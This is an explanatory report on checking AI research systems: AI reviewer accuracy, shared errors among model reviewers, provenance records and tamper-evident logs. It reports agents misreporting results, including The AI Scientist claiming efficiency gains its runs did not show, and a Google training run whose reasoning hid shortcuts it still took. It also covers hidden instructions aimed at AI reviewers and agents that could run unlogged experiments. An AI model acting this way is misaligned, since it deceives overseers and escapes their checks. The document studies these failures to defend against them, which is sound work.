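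The agent's literature search was a sensible precaution, but no search of published work could have found an unpublished dissertation. A search can turn up an earlier report, but finding none doesn't prove that the result is new. A research system should therefore claim only that it found no earlier report, and record which databases it searched, with what terms and on what date. Before a public announcement, its operator can also ask specialists, who often know about unpublished work.

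A system can decide whether to accept a finding without settling who made it first. Later experiments on ART depend on whether the repeats exist and produce RNA, not on who saw them first. Priority matters for credit, patents and publication, but the research can continue before it is settled.

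## Using AI reviewers and measuring their independence

Proof checkers, executable tests and assays cannot verify many of the claims in a research paper. Deciding whether the experiments support the conclusion often takes judgment, and several research systems leave that judgment to an AI reviewer, a language model that reads the work and decides whether it is good enough.

### The reviewer as a gate

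*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system whose last stage is review. A language model writes five reviews of the finished paper, following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It then takes the role of an area chair, weighing the reviews and accepting or rejecting the paper. The developers also used its review scores to compare versions of The AI Scientist, so the reviewer's errors affect both which papers pass and which version looks best.

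They tested the reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, whose decisions are public.

| | Accepts papers that the conference rejected | Rejects papers that the conference accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer, papers from 2017 to 2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| AI reviewer, papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% | 66% |

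The AI reviewer matches human reviewers on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on accepted papers and the accuracy on rejected ones. But human reviewers reject about half of the good papers, while the AI reviewer accepts about half of the bad ones. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from a different conference and conference decisions are themselves noisy.

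When a reviewer decides which papers to accept, accepting bad papers is a more serious fault than rejecting good ones, especially if most submissions are weak. Suppose a system writes 100 papers, of which 10 deserve acceptance. At the 2025 rates, the reviewer would accept 8 of those 10 and 47 of the other 90, so only about 15 percent of the accepted papers would deserve it.

The developers also submitted three hand-picked papers to an ICLR workshop, where one scored above the average threshold for acceptance. Their own researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

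A reviewer that reads only the paper can't see how the experiments were done. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which coding agents wrote 117 computer science papers. When an AI reviewer saw only the manuscripts, the best system's papers scored about as well as the average ICLR 2025 submission. Scores fell sharply when reviewers could also inspect the agents' files, and none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. The most common fault was a lack of experimental rigor. An operator should therefore give the reviewer the code and logs as well as the report.

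### What AI reviewers find and miss

Conference decisions are a poor standard for judging AI reviewers, so researchers also plant errors in real papers and count how many a reviewer reports. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a slightly altered number to a citation that reversed the cited paper's finding. The study also ran each reviewer on unaltered copies and checked whether the problems it flagged there were real.

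| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | Flags judged false, astrophysics | Flags judged false, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
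| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

Skepthical, the researchers' own system, uses agents that download the cited papers, check equations with computer algebra and recompute numbers in code. Claude Code had similar tools but did not have to use them. With a one-sentence prompt, it wrote no scripts and found 29 percent of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and found 61 percent, but still never downloaded a cited paper. Skepthical found 47 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with at most 27 percent for any other reviewer. It had no such lead in machine learning, probably because the models had already been trained on that literature. Operators who want a reviewer to perform a particular check should make it compulsory.

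Sound papers might still fail despite the low rates of false flags. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only three were clearly false. Most papers have some defects, so a system that rejected every flagged paper would reject nearly every paper. The operator has to decide in advance which defects are serious enough to reject a claim.

Missing information is harder to notice than wrong information. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors, some made by altering text and some by deleting it. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without that statement,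 a careful reader would ask whether the authors had tried other analyses. An AI reviewer therefore needs a list of what a report must contain.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, and GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper to reach its score. All these models are from the first half of 2026, and newer ones probably find more. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the errors that research systems make. An operator should therefore test the reviewer on flaws taken from the system's own past work.

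### Leniency and manipulation

AI reviewers' apparent preference for papers written with AI comes mostly from leniency towards weak papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine learning conferences. At ICLR, reviewers who used AI rated human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The extra generosity towards AI-assisted papers disappeared once the researchers accounted for paper quality, because reviewers who used AI were lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. Reviews written entirely by AI distinguished less well between good and bad papers, giving them similar scores.

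The study identified AI use from word frequencies, which is imprecise. It also cites experiments outside peer review in which models did prefer their own text. If a research system's papers are weak, a lenient reviewer will pass too many of them, whether or not it recognises their style.

Leniency also varies between models. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in reviews of ICLR papers. They occurred in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored accepted papers above rejected ones, but Google's gave some rejected papers high scores. The operator therefore has to set the pass mark again after every change of model.

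Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without improving the research. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records. Some authors hid instructions to AI reviewers in public manuscripts. In controlled studies, changes in presentation alone raised scores, and authors could also raise a paper's score by revising it repeatedly in response to a reviewer's feedback. The survey concludes that a test on a fixed set of papers can overstate how reliable a reviewer will be once authors can query the reviewer and adapt their papers.

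A research system can do the same without intending to cheat, because each time it rewrites and resubmits a rejected paper, it gets another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the reviewer passes a flawed claim 20 percent of the time and its verdicts on different drafts are independent. The chance that at least one of five drafts passes is then 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. CycleResearcher, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues audited, goes further and trains its writing model to earn high scores from a reviewer model. Limiting the number of submissions and withholding the final reviewer's detailed comments reduce the problem.

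### When reviewers share a blind spot

A natural remedy is to require several reviewers to agree. If each of three reviewers passes a flawed claim 20 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will pass the same flawed claim 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose that 15 percent of flaws lie in a blind spot that all the reviewers share. Every reviewer passes all of these. For each reviewer's overall rate to stay at 20 percent, it must pass about 5.9 percent of the other flaws. If errors on those are independent, the probability that all three reviewers pass a flawed claim is

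0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059^3 ≈ 0.15.

| Number of reviewers, all of whom must pass the claim | Flawed claims that get through, independent errors | Flawed claims that get through, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 15.0% |

The second reviewer catches most of the errors that additional reviewers can catch, and later reviewers catch almost no more. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal that their errors are correlated, because each reviewer has an error rate of 20 percent whether the errors are correlated or independent.

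Taking a majority vote does not help either when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but nobody could identify it without the answer key.

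This is compatible with Litvak's result, in which pooling the systems raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93, because Litvak counted an error as found if any system reported it. One reviewer is enough to expose an error if the report is specific enough to check. For example, simple arithmetic can confirm a report that a table's percentages add up to 104. Several reviewers are therefore more useful for finding possible flaws than for voting on a paper, provided that something other than another vote confirms each flaw.

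### Estimating shared error from known cases

An operator can measure how often reviewers fail together by giving them cases with known answers:

1. Collect flawed claims of the kind the system produces, including omissions, and mix in sound ones.
2. Have each reviewer judge every claim without seeing the other verdicts.
3. Count the flawed claims that all of them pass, and divide by the number of flawed claims.
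4. Compare the result with the product of the reviewers' separate error rates, which is what independence would predict.
5. Repeat the count for each type of flaw, because a blind spot may affect only one.
6. Count the sound claims that the panel rejects, since a panel that rejects everything also has no shared misses.

If three reviewers each pass 20 percent of 100 flawed claims and their errors are independent, about one claim should get past all three. If 15 do, the reviewers clearly share errors, although the 95 percent interval for the true rate at which all three pass a flawed claim still runs from about 9 to 24 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that this rate is below 0.8 percent, an operator would need about 375 flawed claims, and at least one reviewer would have to reject each of them.

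Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that measuring how strongly each pair of reviewers' errors correlate is not enough to determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three reviewers each pass 20 percent of flawed claims, and any two of them both pass 10 percent. The correlation for each pair is then 0.375. All three fail together on 10 percent of flawed claims if every pair overlaps on the same claims, but never if the three pairs overlap on separate sets.

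Chen then measured joint failure for 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 percent of problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. That is only 17 problems, so the interval is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. These models were solving problems rather than reviewing papers, but any panel that chooses among its members' answers will also be wrong when all its members are wrong.

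Some of the errors that two models share can be detected without known answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a method that gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If both models accept both statements, they must have accepted the same false one. The share of statement pairs on which this happens is a lower limit on the models' shared error. In the paper's tests, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the method exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that two models' written answers both accepted. It missed the rest because at least one model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, and those consistent answers look exactly like a correct verdict.

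### Do different model families help?

Many designers assume that models from different companies make different mistakes. For two reviewers that pass flawed claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with a correlation ρ between their errors, the rate at which both pass the same flawed claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues applied this formula to pairs of models from five families. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8. With another method, that rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4.

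Under the formula, if each reviewer passes 20 percent of flawed claims, lowering the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both pass from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving both reviewers, so that each passes 15 percent, reduces it to 6.8 percent. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore reduce shared errors more than using a reviewer from another company.

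Other measurements also find only a small advantage from mixing families. Chen's correlations were 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models to estimate unfamiliar quantities and found no clear difference between families. Better models may make the problem worse, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

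Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right. Part of the correlation may come from the answer key, which was the majority opinion of 100 people on questions that are sometimes ambiguous. Several of the models are also old, including GPT-4o from 2024.

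Giving reviewers different methods can work better than using models from different companies. Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between six types of reviewer on the astrophysics papers. Skepthical and Claude Code both used Claude Opus 4.7 for part of their work, but their errors on numbers and citations had a correlation of only about 0.04. Their detection rates imply that both missed only about one of the 45 numerical errors. Both missed about 18 of the 45 citation errors because each was poor at finding them, so independence helps only when the individual reviewers are reasonably good.

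### An audit of 21 research systems

Wang and colleagues checked each of their 21 research systems for the three weaknesses in the table below. They coded a weakness as strong if the system had it without a serious remedy, weak if the system had a partial remedy, and mitigated if an outside operation decided whether a result counted.

| Weakness | Strong | Weak | Mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single score steers the search | 17 | 4 | 0 |
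| Validation comes only from inside | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| The work ends in a score or paper, with no route to outside critique | 19 | 2 | 0 |

Three existing systems only partly meet this demanding standard. ARIS has models from several families review its work, but they are all language models. AutoResearchClaw checks that citations are genuine, which is only weak evidence that the claims are true. The AI Scientist's workshop submission received human reviews, but they came after the system had finished and did not affect what it did next.

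The zeros in the last column partly reflect the choice of systems. Wang and colleagues chose the 21 from a survey of more than 100 papers and code repositories, and set aside specialised systems with built-in outside checks. Four of those specialised systems, including Robin and Latent-Y, received at least one mitigated label. The audit therefore describes a common design but does not show how common it is.

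The coding also leaves room for judgment. AIDE searches for programs that score well on tests such as Kaggle leaderboards, which rank entries in data science contests, and Wang and colleagues classify its validation as internal. ERA also searches for programs that do well on public leaderboards, but they cite it as a system with an external check. They worked from public documents, used broad categories and report no measure of agreement between coders. In the audit by Ding and colleagues, coders agreed less on matters of interpretation.

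### The argument against self-certification

From this audit Wang and colleagues argue for "autonomous execution under non-autonomous epistemic control". The system may do all the research, but it may not set the conditions under which its own claims count as true. Their argument has five steps:

1. A result has scientific standing only if evidence and critics outside the system can overturn it.
2. Developers who want a loop to run cheaply and without interruption tend to choose checks that the loop can perform itself.
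3. A validator that resembles the producer may share its mistakes, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.
4. Adding one outside element is not enough, because an outside check has no effect if the loop keeps claims that fail it.
5. A system can submit to outside checks and still do the research by itself.

The first step is a view about what science requires, and a company that only wants faster training code might not share it. The company would still want its results to be true, so it would still need the third step, which the measurements of shared error support well. The audit is consistent with the second step but cannot show that the wish for autonomy caused the designs. The fourth step mostly follows from what it means for a check to decide something. The evidence for the fifth step is the four systems with outside checks, but two of them rely on an expert during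 the work. CRISPR-GPT requires a specialist's approval at critical points, and a mathematician supervised a project to formalize a plasma physics result. Only Robin and Latent-Y, which rely on laboratory assays, suggest that outside control can work without routine human checking.

One objection is that outside validation cannot keep up with what the agents produce. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents broad research topics and told them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, papers and proofs that would take the two researchers months to review. Fresh agents had reviewed every result, and the researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked themselves.

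Wang and colleagues suggest saving outside checks until the system is about to accept a finding. This makes the work manageable, but the capacity for outside checks still limits how many findings the system can accept. If a laboratory can test 20 claims a week, the system can accept at most 20 findings of that kind a week, however many it proposes. AI reviewers can help choose which 20 to test, but the others have to remain provisional. The limit matters much less in mathematics, where a proof checker can handle the volume.

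Another objection is that a sufficiently diverse group of models could be independent. Wang and colleagues accept that this is possible but say that developers must demonstrate it. The errors of models from different companies overlap heavily, which supports this requirement. The results for Skepthical and Claude Code are more favorable to reviewers that use different methods. A developer who measured a low rate of shared error on realistic flaws would have a good case for counting such a reviewer as independent for flaws of that type.

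Human reviewers at NeurIPS had no higher balanced accuracy than the AI reviewer in The AI Scientist, but a second human opinion seems to add more than a second model's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In Kohli's experiments, the human annotators together were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, and the models to 2.2 to 2.5. Neither study measured peer review, where the gap may be smaller. The results still suggest that replacing several human reviewers with the same number of models would remove some protection against shared errors, even if each model were as accurate as the person it replaced.

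### Recording who validated each claim

Wang and colleagues propose that every system keep a validator provenance record. For each claim, the record lists who or what validated it, how independent the validator was of the claim's producer, what evidence the validator inspected, and whether its verdict changed the later search. The table shows two invented entries for the claim that a smaller batch size lowers the loss.

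| Field | AI reviewer | Locked test |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | A language model with a detailed review prompt | A script that the operator wrote and runs on a separate server |
| Independence from the producer | Different company; both models missed 12 of 100 planted flaws | Uses no language model; the agent cannot read or change it |
| Evidence inspected | The written report, but not the logs | Loss figures from all 58 runs |
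| Effect on the search | None; the agent filed the comments | The agent dropped the claim and restored the old batch size |

The review in the first entry may have been useful, but it decided nothing. Wang and colleagues would not count a reviewer from the producer's own model family as independent validation unless its verdict depended on some outside constraint. They do not say how to measure independence. A measured rate of shared error, as in the first entry, is more informative than which company made the reviewer. A review also does not count as validation if the producer can alter the reviewer.

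The record is also useful after a mistake. If an operator discovers that a reviewer overlooks missing control experiments, the operator can use the record to find every claim that depended on that reviewer alone and have those claims checked again.

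## Keeping a provenance record that does not rest on the system's own account

An outsider needs a provenance record to find out how the system arrived at a claim, because a validator record lists only who checked it. The agent that did the work can write a clear account of its steps, but it may leave things out or get them wrong. As much of the record as possible should therefore come from something other than the agent.

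### What to record for one claim

An outsider would need every item in the table to rebuild or dispute, for example, the claim that halving the depth setting of autoresearch's small language model lowers its loss in five-minute runs on an Apple desktop computer. The example entries are invented. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice two different files never have the same one.

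| Item | Example entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | Hashes of the training and validation files | Nobody can tell whether a different result comes from different data |
| Code commit | Identifiers of the exact saved scripts, one for each depth | The published script may not be the one that ran |
| Environment | Operating system, library versions, chip and memory | The same code may complete fewer training steps in five minutes |
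| Seeds | 1 to 29 for each version | A lucky run looks like any other |
| Prompts and model version | The agent's full instructions, exact model name and settings | Nobody can tell what the operator asked for, or which model did the work |
| Tool calls | 58 training runs, each with its start time, output and whether it crashed | Failed and repeated runs disappear |
| Discarded attempts | 11 other changes, with their losses | A correction for multiple testing uses too small a count |
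| Decision to accept | Required fall 0.02, measured fall 0.34, accepted by version 3 of the operator's test script | Nobody can tell which rule applied, or who applied it |

Discarded attempts are easy to lose, because a system often displays only its current best version. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose an append-only log. When a system drops a candidate or revises a claim, it adds an entry and leaves the old one in place. If it rewrites its own prompts or tests, it also adds an entry for each new version and records which version produced each later result.

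### A claim as a small graph

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a common vocabulary for provenance. It has three basic categories:

- an entity is a thing with fixed content, such as a data file, a version of a script or a claim;
- an activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as a training run;
- an agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity, so the term covers more than AI agents.

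Named relations connect them. The claim about depth becomes this graph:

1. The training runs (activity) used the two scripts, the data and the seeds (entities).
2. The training runs generated the loss file (entity).
3. The comparison (activity) used the loss file and the written rejection rule (entity).
4. The comparison generated the verdict (entity).
5. The claim (entity) derives from the loss file.
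6. The AI agent was responsible for the training runs, and the operator's test script for the comparison.
7. The test script acted on behalf of the operator.

A reader can start at the claim and follow these links back to the loss file, the runs, and finally the scripts and data.

The PROV graph still lacks the most important link, which is whether the evidence supports the claim. If the loss file had shown no improvement and the agent had written the claim anyway, the graph would look the same, because the claim would still derive from that file. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, points out that PROV has no relation for support or contradiction. PROV's relations describe how something came about, whereas support depends on comparing the contents of the evidence with those of the claim. The survey therefore adds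 both relations. It also separates support from influence, since a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

### A 4.2-point gain that the log does not support

Yin and colleagues illustrate the missing link with a hypothetical case. An agent's draft paper credits a new method with a 4.2-point gain in accuracy, while the log of the experiment records less than that, or no gain at all.

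A conventional trace lists every model or tool call in order, with its duration. Yin and colleagues sketch one that covers a run of more than six hours and over 800 events. In such a trace, the sentence about the 4.2 points appears somewhere in one model output, and the experiment log may appear only as a file path in a tool's output. Both entries are accurate, but nothing connects them. A reader would have to suspect the sentence, work out which file it relies on and look up the figure there.

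The proposed format needs six records to expose the problem.

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1. Experiment log | Identifier, hash and the location of the results table |
| 2. Draft | Identifier and hash of the text |
| 3. Extraction step | Takes the claim from the draft, and names the version of the program that did so |
| 4. Claim | The sentence, a link to the experiment log, and the row and value it relies on |
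| 5. Checking step | Runs a numerical checker on the claim and the log |
| 6. Verdict | "Unsupported", with the reason, the claimed value and the logged value |

A reviewer can now list every claim marked as unsupported, see the two numbers side by side and follow the links back to the draft. The fourth record matters most because it ties the sentence to a particular row of a particular table, which lets a very simple program compare the numbers. In another of the invented examples, the paper gives a score of 87.4 where the table has 84.7. Two digits are swapped, an error a human reader could easily miss.

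The method can fail if a claim links to the wrong row, because the checker then compares the wrong numbers. It can also fail if the extraction step misses a claim, especially a vague one such as "substantially more robust". Yin and colleagues require every claim in the final report to have an evidence link, a failed check or a label marking it as unsupported, but a program can enforce this only for extracted claims. They say the hardest open question is what deserves its own record. They also propose timing reviewers with and without such records, but report no results.

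Links like this would have helped in the dispute over the A-Lab's materials. Each claim that a material was new would have linked to the sample, the X-ray file, the program that identified the material, the reference database and the rule for what counts as new. Critics could then have identified which of these was wrong without reconstructing the analysis. The laboratory's developers published a correction in 2026, and their paper's title now says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

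*EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of benefits. It describes a research system that works from a graph of this kind. Each claim must have a chain from a hypothesis through an experiment to a finding. The system inspects the chains, redoes whatever depends on a weak step, and returns to an earlier version if a repair makes things worse. It writes its paper only when every claim it keeps has a complete chain. On the researchers' measure of claim support, the system scored 37.85 percent, compared with 27 percent for the best rival using the same language model.

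That is a clear improvement, but most claims apparently still lacked support, even though the system's own inspection was meant to remove them. The inspector is part of the system and probably accepts links that an outside evaluation would reject. A graph makes it possible to check the links, but someone independent still has to do so.

### Four measures of auditability

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose the Auditable Autonomous Research standard for agents that search the literature and write reports. They call an agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them. The reviewers may use only the report, the provenance graph and the cited sources. If they have to rerun experiments or reconstruct the reasoning from logs, the agent fails.

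The standard has four measures:

- **Provenance coverage** is the number of claims with a complete path back to their sources, divided by the number of all claims.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim. Each pair of claim and source receives a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the source implies the claim, and the pair counts as sound if the score exceeds a threshold chosen for the field.
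- **Contradiction transparency** is the number of conflicts between sources that the system reports, divided by the number that exist.
- **Audit effort** is the average time in minutes that an expert needs to verify a claim, given its path and its sources.

In the paper's illustration, an agent reads four sources on whether language models answer long factual questions more accurately when they can look up documents. It makes three claims, including that looking up documents is best for all factual tasks. Only one of the three has a complete path, so coverage is 0.33. One of four citations holds up, so soundness is 0.25. The agent mentions neither of two conflicts, so contradiction transparency is 0. A redesigned agent that records its reasoning steps scores 1.0 on all three measures. These scores show how the formulas work and are not experimental results.

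Coverage and soundness have to be interpreted together. A claim with a path to an irrelevant source raises coverage, and the error shows up only in soundness. A claim with no source lowers coverage but doesn't affect soundness.

The other two measures are harder to apply. Nobody has a complete list of the conflicts in a literature, so the denominator of contradiction transparency is unknown. An operator could estimate the measure by planting known conflicts, as researchers plant errors to test AI reviewers. Measuring audit effort takes experts' time. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path instead, but one obscure step can take longer to verify than ten simple ones.

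Soundness is also an imperfect measure, because the score usually comes from a language model that makes mistakes when judging whether one text implies another. When the evidence is a set of measurements, it is more reliable to have a program recompute the claimed number from the raw data.

### Do logs suffice, and do graphs cost too much?

Rasheed and colleagues argue that a log with timestamps is not enough, although some developers think it is, since it is easy to collect and omits nothing that the system did. They cite a case from an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist. The system was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while keeping its accuracy. Accuracy rose, but the new method needed 23 percent more computation and 18 percent more time. The system's paper still claimed better training efficiency and gave accuracy as the main evidence. The evaluators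 needed hours with the code and the logs to work out what had happened. If the record had linked the goal to the measure meant to test it, a reviewer would have seen at once that the efficiency claim rested on accuracy.

In another experiment, the same system planned to split its data in several ways and test its method on each split. After changes to the code, it effectively tested only one split, but the paper still described the full plan. A program could have found the discrepancy by comparing the plan with the list of runs.

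The evaluators in these cases found the errors using the logs, but the logs lacked links that would have made the search quick. Speed matters a great deal when a system produces hundreds of claims. A graph can't replace the log, though, because many of its links are judgments, and anyone who doubts a judgment has to check the log to see what actually ran.

The objection about cost is partly right. In reply, Rasheed and colleagues cite systems in which graph-based memory reduced agents' costs and raised their success rates, and they say that automatic checks take milliseconds per claim. But the graphs in those systems help agents complete tasks, which is different from helping outsiders audit the agents, and the paper contains no cost measurements of its own.

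The record can be more detailed in some places than in others. Yin and colleagues suggest identifiers and hashes for most files, and full evidence links for selected claims. For the claim about depth, this means hashing 58 small files and linking one sentence to two averages, which takes almost no time compared with nearly five hours of training. Checking takes more work when a person or a model has to judge every link, as in a long literature review. An operator can limit that work by checking only the claims that the system is about to accept as findings.

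### Why the system's narrative is not a record

*From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes three sources for the entries in a provenance record. The software that runs the agent can log an event as it happens. A person or a model can infer a link afterwards, for example by judging that a table supports a sentence. Or the agent can declare the link itself, as it does whenever it cites a source. The survey treats declared links as the weakest, because an agent can cite a passage it never used or act on a note it never mentions. The agent's written reasoning belongs in the same category, because it may not match the computation behind the answer.

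A training accident at Google shows how far a system's account can diverge from its actual behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

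| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Terms for shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61 percent |
| Features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts | Up 26 percent |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2 to 36.4 percent |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer. If shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the features that indicate them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Google avoided this mistake because it also examined the solutions. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

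The case concerns reasoning during training, so it does not prove that an agent's laboratory reports would change in the same way. It is still a good reason not to penalise an agent for admitting problems, since its reports may look better while its work does not improve. Even at the start, about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned.

An agent's report could also leave out an obstacle, such as a missing file that kept the agent from finishing part of an analysis, and a reader couldn't tell from the report alone. A log of tool calls would show the failed attempt to open the file.

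An agent's account can still help a reviewer decide where to look. It can explain why the agent tried something, which a log of commands does not. The record should store the account as the agent's statement and keep it separate from what the software logged.

### Capture by the execution environment

An agent acts through other software, which receives its requests and carries them out. This execution environment is the best place to create the record, because it handles each action directly and does not depend on the agent's description. For the experiment on depth, it would work as follows:

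1. The agent requests a training run.
2. The environment hashes the script and the data, notes the seed, the model version and the time, and writes them to a store that the agent cannot change.
3. It starts the run itself and captures the output, including any error messages.
4. It stores the loss file with its hash and gives the agent a copy.
5. When the agent makes a claim, it has to name the stored files that the claim relies on, and a separate program reads the numbers from those files.

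This works only if the agent has no other way to run experiments. An agent that can start a program on another machine could try 40 versions there and submit only the best one.

Hashes make later changes detectable. If the record stores the hash of the loss file, anyone can hash the file again and compare. To protect the record itself, each entry can include the hash of the entry before it. If *r*ₜ is the content of entry *t* and *H* is the function that computes hashes, then

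*h*ₜ = *H*(*r*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁).

Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the operator should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, which can then notice if the log no longer matches the hash it received.

A digital signature shows where an entry came from. The environment signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The agent must not have access to the secret key, or it could sign false entries. Attestation offers stronger protection, typically by using special hardware to certify which software created the record.

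| Question | Can hashes and signatures answer it? |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the loss file since the run? | Yes, if an outside party holds a later hash from the log |
| Did the execution environment write this entry? | Yes, as long as its key stayed secret |
| Did the run measure the loss correctly? | No, because a faulty script produces an intact file of wrong numbers |
| Does the record include every attempt? | No, because an experiment run elsewhere leaves no entry |
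| Does the evidence support the claim? | No, because that requires comparing their contents |

An operator can partly check for missing attempts by comparing the record with something the agent does not control, such as the bill for computing time. If the record accounts for five hours of training but the machine was busy for nine, the other four hours need an explanation.

Reviewers can audit a record even if some of its data is confidential. Yin and colleagues propose that a system hide the contents of an entry but keep the entry and its hash in the record. A reviewer can then tell whether the operator is withholding evidence or the evidence does not exist.

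Few developers seem to protect their records in these ways. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no mention of tamper protection, signing or attestation in the descriptions of the tracing systems it reviewed. Outsiders therefore have to trust whoever holds the log, usually the organisation that made the claim.

### What developers publish now

Developers now normally publish their code, but not a record of what happened when it ran. Ding and colleagues checked what the developers of 24 research systems had disclosed.

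| Disclosed | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 of 24 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| How the developers selected the reported results | 16 of 24 | 67% |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 of 24 | 38% |

The last figure rises only to 41 percent if the two systems that predate language-model agents are left out. Developers' records may be worse than the table suggests, because a developer who published a list of seeds but no trace still counts in the last row, and Ding and colleagues did not test whether any of the code runs. But developers may also keep better records privately than they publish. The figures for code, prompts and traces are fairly reliable, since a second coder agreed on 90 percent of a sample, but the coders agreed only 60 percent of the time on how developers selected results.

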